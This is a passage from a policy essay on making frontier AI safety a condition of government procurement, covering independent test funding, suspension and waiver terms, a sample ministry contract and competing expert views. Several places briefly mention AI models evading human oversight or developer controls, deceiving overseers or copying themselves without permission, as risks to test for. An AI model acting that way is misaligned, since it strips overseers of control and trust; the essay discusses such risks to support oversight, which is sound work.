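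Electronics Watch is independent of the companies it monitors because it answers to the public buyers that fund it. Illinois's audit rule gives AI auditors only part of that independence. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, by contrast, a central fund paid the auditors and the plants could not choose them.

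Public buyers could set up a similar fund for AI. US agencies committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, so a 0.5% levy would raise $36 million. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the offices that oversee them, which suggests that governments could collect the money. Finding qualified testers who do not work for the developers would probably be harder.

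The monitor would also need some independence from the buyers. In the spring of 2026, the US government was fighting Anthropic in court while considering whether to review the company's models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that reviewers step aside when their part of government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. A shared monitor could follow the same rule. It should also publish its methods, though not all of its test questions, so that developers can challenge unfair treatment.

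### Repairs, waivers and subcontractors

At Dong Thanh, the Vietnamese uniform factory, the monitor asked for repairs while orders continued. The same approach suits many AI faults. If a filter stops blocking requests for malware, the developer can fix it for every customer in days. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, so a contract that relied only on repairs would offer little protection against theft.

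A safety condition should let the buyer suspend a model immediately, set a date for the repair and require a new test before staff use the model again. GSA's June draft required officials to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a fault before ending its contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring. That is reasonable for termination, which can cost a supplier millions, but the same rule for suspension would keep a dangerous model in use while the supplier worked on a fix. The buyer should also check later versions, because an old fault may return, as some did at Dong Thanh.

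Waivers weakened San Francisco's sweatshop rules, but federal agencies rarely used the exceptions to the recycling rules. This is probably partly because an agency can find another brand of recycled paper fairly easily, while San Francisco had no uniform supplier that complied with its rules.

Frontier AI looks more like the uniforms. A ministry may want the most capable model and find that only one company sells it. Defence and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to seek exemptions and can keep their purchases secret. California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so state law does little to restrain military and intelligence uses.

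A waiver should therefore cover one model and one use, and expire within a few months. The official who signs it should give a reason and explain how the agency will reduce the risk in the meantime. The government should publish each waiver and the total value of exempted purchases, so that outsiders can tell when exceptions have become the norm. For secret purchases, the agency could report to a legislative committee instead. For a federal review of AI models, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests periodic classified reports to Congress and GAO audits, and the same arrangements could cover waivers.

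A flow-down clause is weak if the main supplier has no influence over the company that has to comply. A small firm that builds its product on a large developer's model could hardly demand to inspect that developer.

The developer could solve this by preparing one set of safety evidence for each model, for all its resellers to give their customers. The reseller would have to name the exact model and tell the buyer when it changed. If the developer refused to provide evidence, the reseller would have to arrange the tests or use another model. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the reseller could test its own copy, but neither it nor the ministry could withdraw copies other people already had.

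### A safety condition for a ministry

Suppose a European ministry wants an AI assistant for 20,000 staff and expects to pay €20 per person a month, or €4.8 million a year. It could put these terms in the contract:

1. The supplier must show that the developer assessed this model under a published frontier safety framework, or provide equivalent evidence. It must tell the ministry if the developer weakens any part of the framework that applies to this model.
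2. Before staff use the model, an outside tester that the ministry approves must check whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it tries to evade human oversight. The results must meet limits that the ministry published in its call for offers. Each new model needs a new test, but urgent security fixes do not.
3. The supplier must notify the ministry within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen the model's weights or that the model has evaded the developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt.
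4. The ministry may suspend the model at once and stop paying until the supplier has fixed a serious problem and the model has passed a new test.

The framework term is the most vulnerable under the EU's rule that conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. Demanding a framework for all the developer's models would set a condition on general company policy, which the directive's introduction rules out. Under the term above, the developer has to explain only how it assessed the model on offer. A court would probably treat that like a question about how a mill bleached its paper, although no court has ruled on a condition of this kind.

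The ministry must also be able to verify the answers. It can read the framework, but it needs an auditor to check whether the developer followed it. The Illinois audits may help from 2028, because developers must publish a summary and a redacted report that any buyer can read.

The tests and the right to suspend fit the rule easily, since they concern the product and its use. The incident term fits as long as it covers only the model the ministry is buying. Under that limit, the ministry would have no right to be told if the developer lost the weights of an unreleased model.

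Future EU law may give buyers more room. A leaked draft of the new procurement regulation accepted indirect as well as direct links to the subject matter, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. The draft also let buyers exclude a company they considered too unreliable to address risks to security or public safety. According to Europalov, the Commission's final proposal enables buyers to address such risks and sometimes requires them to. A ministry might one day use such a rule to exclude a developer with dangerously poor security across the whole company. This is speculative, and McCann FitzGerald expects buyers to find the exclusion hard to apply consistently.

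An American agency could probably use all four terms, because they concern the model it buys and resemble what a careful private customer might ask for. A city might have more trouble, because California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could argue that it was only choosing software for its own use, but a general ordinance like its sweatshop law would be legally riskier than terms in a single contract. Illinois also bars its municipalities from regulating frontier models.

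The ministry's limited buying power is another problem. If the supplier makes a 15% profit, the contract earns it €720,000 a year. Suppose each outside test costs €500,000, an invented figure, and the developer releases two models a year. Paying €1 million for the tests would leave the supplier with a loss of €280,000 a year, so it would decline the contract. If a second ministry of the same size accepted the same test reports, the two contracts would earn €1.44 million a year, enough to cover the tests. The example shows why a shared report matters more than a strict clause in one contract.

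| Term | EU link rule | American limits | Can the ministry check it? | Can one ministry get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Probably lawful if it covers only this model | Probably lawful on the same basis | Only with an independent audit | Yes, because large developers already publish one |
| Outside tests | Lawful | Very likely lawful | Yes, with a qualified tester | Perhaps not, unless buyers share the cost |
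| Incident notice | Lawful for this model | Probably lawful | Mostly depends on the developer's honesty | Probably, because it costs little |
| Suspension | Lawful | Very likely lawful | Yes | Yes, but it needs a second model to switch to |

All four terms could therefore apply in some form to the model the ministry buys. They would not control how the developer trains its other models or uses them internally. They might still affect those models indirectly, for example if better server security protected them too. Nobody has measured whether AI contracts have this effect.

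The terms would add most where the laws do not already require disclosure. The ministry would get test results before it uses a model, and notice of a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The framework term would add less. The ministry would mainly gain a warning when the developer lowered its own standards, and a reason to reconsider the purchase.

### Should governments use contracts for this?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to go further than this ministry. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, it proposed that developers complete a federal safety evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release" before they could win federal contracts. The review would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for frontier training, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group based the thresholds on companies because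 a model's abilities also depend on the tools around it, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon become obsolete.

The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group also suggested considering other risks, such as a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission. Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) notes that CAISI already reviewed some models under voluntary agreements, so the main novelty was that labs would have to pass to get government contracts.

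The proposal's trigger is sensible because officials would look for danger before release instead of waiting for a disaster. Its effect would depend on how much a developer would lose by failing the review. A developer that, like Anthropic, earns little of its revenue from governments might give up those contracts to avoid a long delay. But news that a model had failed a federal safety review could also frighten private customers, which might matter more than the contracts.

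The rule would be easier to defend in court if it covered only the models agencies buy. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but the order did not include the contract condition the group had asked for (Mintz, 2026).

Besides contract conditions, Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter called for mandatory reporting under defence production law and for Congress to create an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties. In August, the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed binding federal rules for a handful of developers and would let states set stricter ones. The federal rules would also cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

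Schoemaker, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more optimistic about procurement as an enforcement tool. He argues that federal purchasing helped make the US government's cybersecurity framework a standard that companies and governments adopted around the world. Companies that change their practices for a government contract often extend those changes to commercial customers.

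Yet many of the Pentagon's suppliers falsely claimed to follow the cybersecurity rules, so a standard can spread much faster than compliance with it. To address this, Schoemaker proposes letting suppliers of low-risk systems assess themselves, while outside auditors would examine the riskiest systems and officials would make the final decision. He criticizes the rules in force in 2024 for treating an AI sorting arm on an assembly line much like the AI that guides a missile.

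Classifying systems by their use works less well for frontier AI. The same model might summarize meeting minutes in one office and search for software vulnerabilities in another, and a thief who stole its weights could use it for either. Buyers would need to classify the model by its most dangerous abilities as well as its intended use.

Sanchez-Graells thinks governments should stop expecting procurement to regulate AI. He argues that public buyers lack the technical skill to test complex systems and don't have a regulator's position or powers. They are therefore likely to adopt industry-written standards and accept suppliers' own assessments. Outside auditors may not solve the problem, because buyers who can't judge an AI system may also be unable to judge an audit of it.

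In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanchez-Graells adds that the buyer has to control both the company that supplies the AI and the government office that wants to use it. This matters for frontier safety because the buyer may want fewer restrictions than the supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. He proposes an independent authority to oversee the public sector's use of AI. In a statement published by the University of Bristol, he calls the hope that public buying power will rein in big technology companies "fanciful".

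His argument is persuasive against leaving each ministry to write and check its own AI safety rules. It is weaker against a contract that relies on a regulator's standard and a shared monitor's tests, because the purchasing officer then only has to check that a valid report exists. His main example is also AI used to detect tax or benefit fraud, where much of the danger comes from the government's own decisions. But industry could still influence a shared monitor, which will struggle to stay independent if most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to.

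The Foundation for American Innovation has the opposite worry, that the government will ask for so much that good suppliers leave. In its comment on GSA's March draft, it predicted that the clause would shrink the supplier pool, slow updates and raise prices. Companies might have to maintain separate products for the government, a practice the FedRAMP cloud programme has been trying to move away from. The think tank preferred a short set of protections for every contract, with further requirements only where a particular use required them.

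This objection is serious in a market with so few suppliers. If a ministry has four possible bidders and a safety term drives away two, the remaining two can charge more and have less reason to accept other conditions. Delayed updates are also a concern, because the old model may have security holes that remain in use until its replacement passes a test.

But the objection applies much more to some safety terms than to others. A special training method for one government would require a separate product, whereas a test report could cover the existing commercial model and be used by other customers too. Suppliers also seem able to accept GSA's seven-day warning about weaker guardrails. It is harder to predict whether they would accept outside tests with a real chance of failing, because no government has yet made such tests a general condition of buying frontier AI.
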